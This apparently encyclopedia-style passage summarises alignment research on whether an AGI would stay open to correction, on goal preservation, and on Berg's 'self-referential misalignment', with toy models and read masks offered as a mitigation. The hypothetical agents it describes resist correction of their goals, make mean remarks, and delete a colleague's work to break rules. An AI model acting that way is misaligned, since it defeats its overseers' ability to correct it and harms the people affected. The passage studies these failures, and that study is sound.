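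He later offered an explanation based on Approval Reward. He thinks people's desires about their own desires come mostly from what would impress their friends and the people they admire. If those people admire open-mindedness, being open to change feels good in itself. An AGI without Approval Reward wouldn't have this source of openness, so its desires about its own desires would mostly follow from the outcomes it wanted.

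A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubted that we can learn much about smarter agents from the human example. The commenter argued that most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found it unexpectedly hard to find a stable design for an agent with no incentive to preserve its goals. The commenter therefore thought it unlikely that an AGI would just happen to stay open to correction as it became more intelligent.

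The same commenter argued that some desires give you much more reason to preserve them than others. If your quickest route to work goes through a passage that smells terrible, you might wear a mask that filters the air. Your dislike of the smell gives you no reason to object to the mask, because it concerns what you smell at the moment, not whether you go on disliking it. A desire about how the future should go does give you a reason to keep it, because losing it would make that future less likely.

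This distinction matters for a built-in dislike of rule-breaking. If the dislike is only an unpleasant reaction to the thought "I'm breaking a rule", it may not motivate the agent to preserve it, and the agent's long-term goals could give the agent a reason to want it gone. Earlier in the same discussion, Byrnes pointed out that an agent can dislike something both in itself and for its consequences. A marathon runner, for example, can dislike stubbing a toe because it hurts and because it would slow them down. This shows that such a dislike can exist, but not that it would last in an agent with strong reasons to get rid of it.

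### When the agent's motives conflict

The AI safety researcher Cameron Berg draws on Byrnes's work to describe a conflict between what an agent wants and what kind of agent it wants to be. In Berg's example, Jim dislikes Brussels sprouts because he has an innate aversion to bitter food. But he likes the idea of being someone who eats them, partly because he cares what his girlfriend thinks of his diet. If that idea is attractive enough, he eats the sprouts.

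That's harmless, but the aversion exists to protect Jim from poison, and his picture of himself has overridden it. Berg worries that an AGI could start with safe desires about what to do and then override them in the same way. Berg calls this self-referential misalignment.

Berg also imagines a chatbot that has learned to value mean remarks at −75, funny ones at 25, true ones at 35 and surprising ones at 10. A remark that is all four has a value of −5, so the chatbot says nothing, which is worth 0. But it might come to resent always being nice. If the thought of staying quiet also activates "I'm always nice", and that feature has a weight of −10, staying quiet is now worth −10, which is less than the remark. The chatbot then makes the remark, although it dislikes mean remarks as much as before.

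Berg says this can happen only if an agent keeps learning while in use, can model itself, and can value parts of that model and act on those values. Preventing the agent from modelling itself might not work, because it could learn what it was like from its effects on the world, such as trees it had cut down. A read mask targets the third requirement instead, so the agent could know that it was always nice without resenting it.

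Byrnes agreed that this kind of failure is likely and serious enough to consider separately, but his later account suggests that its importance depends on the reward function. Without Approval Reward, he expects most of an AGI's desires to be about things other than itself, so reflecting on them would mostly help it pursue them more effectively. An AGI with Approval Reward could change as much as people do when they reflect on their urges, or more, because it would have more ways to modify itself.

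The small model's results are less reassuring for an AGI without Approval Reward, because absorption can happen with any kind of reward. After the agent has been rewarded for ten kinds of misdeed, "I break rules when it pays" has a weight of 0.91. If the agent has separately learned to dislike deleting a colleague's work, with a weight of −0.5, a plan to break a rule by deleting that work still has a value of 0.41. Masking the self-model feature lowers the plan's value to −0.5, and the agent leaves the work alone.
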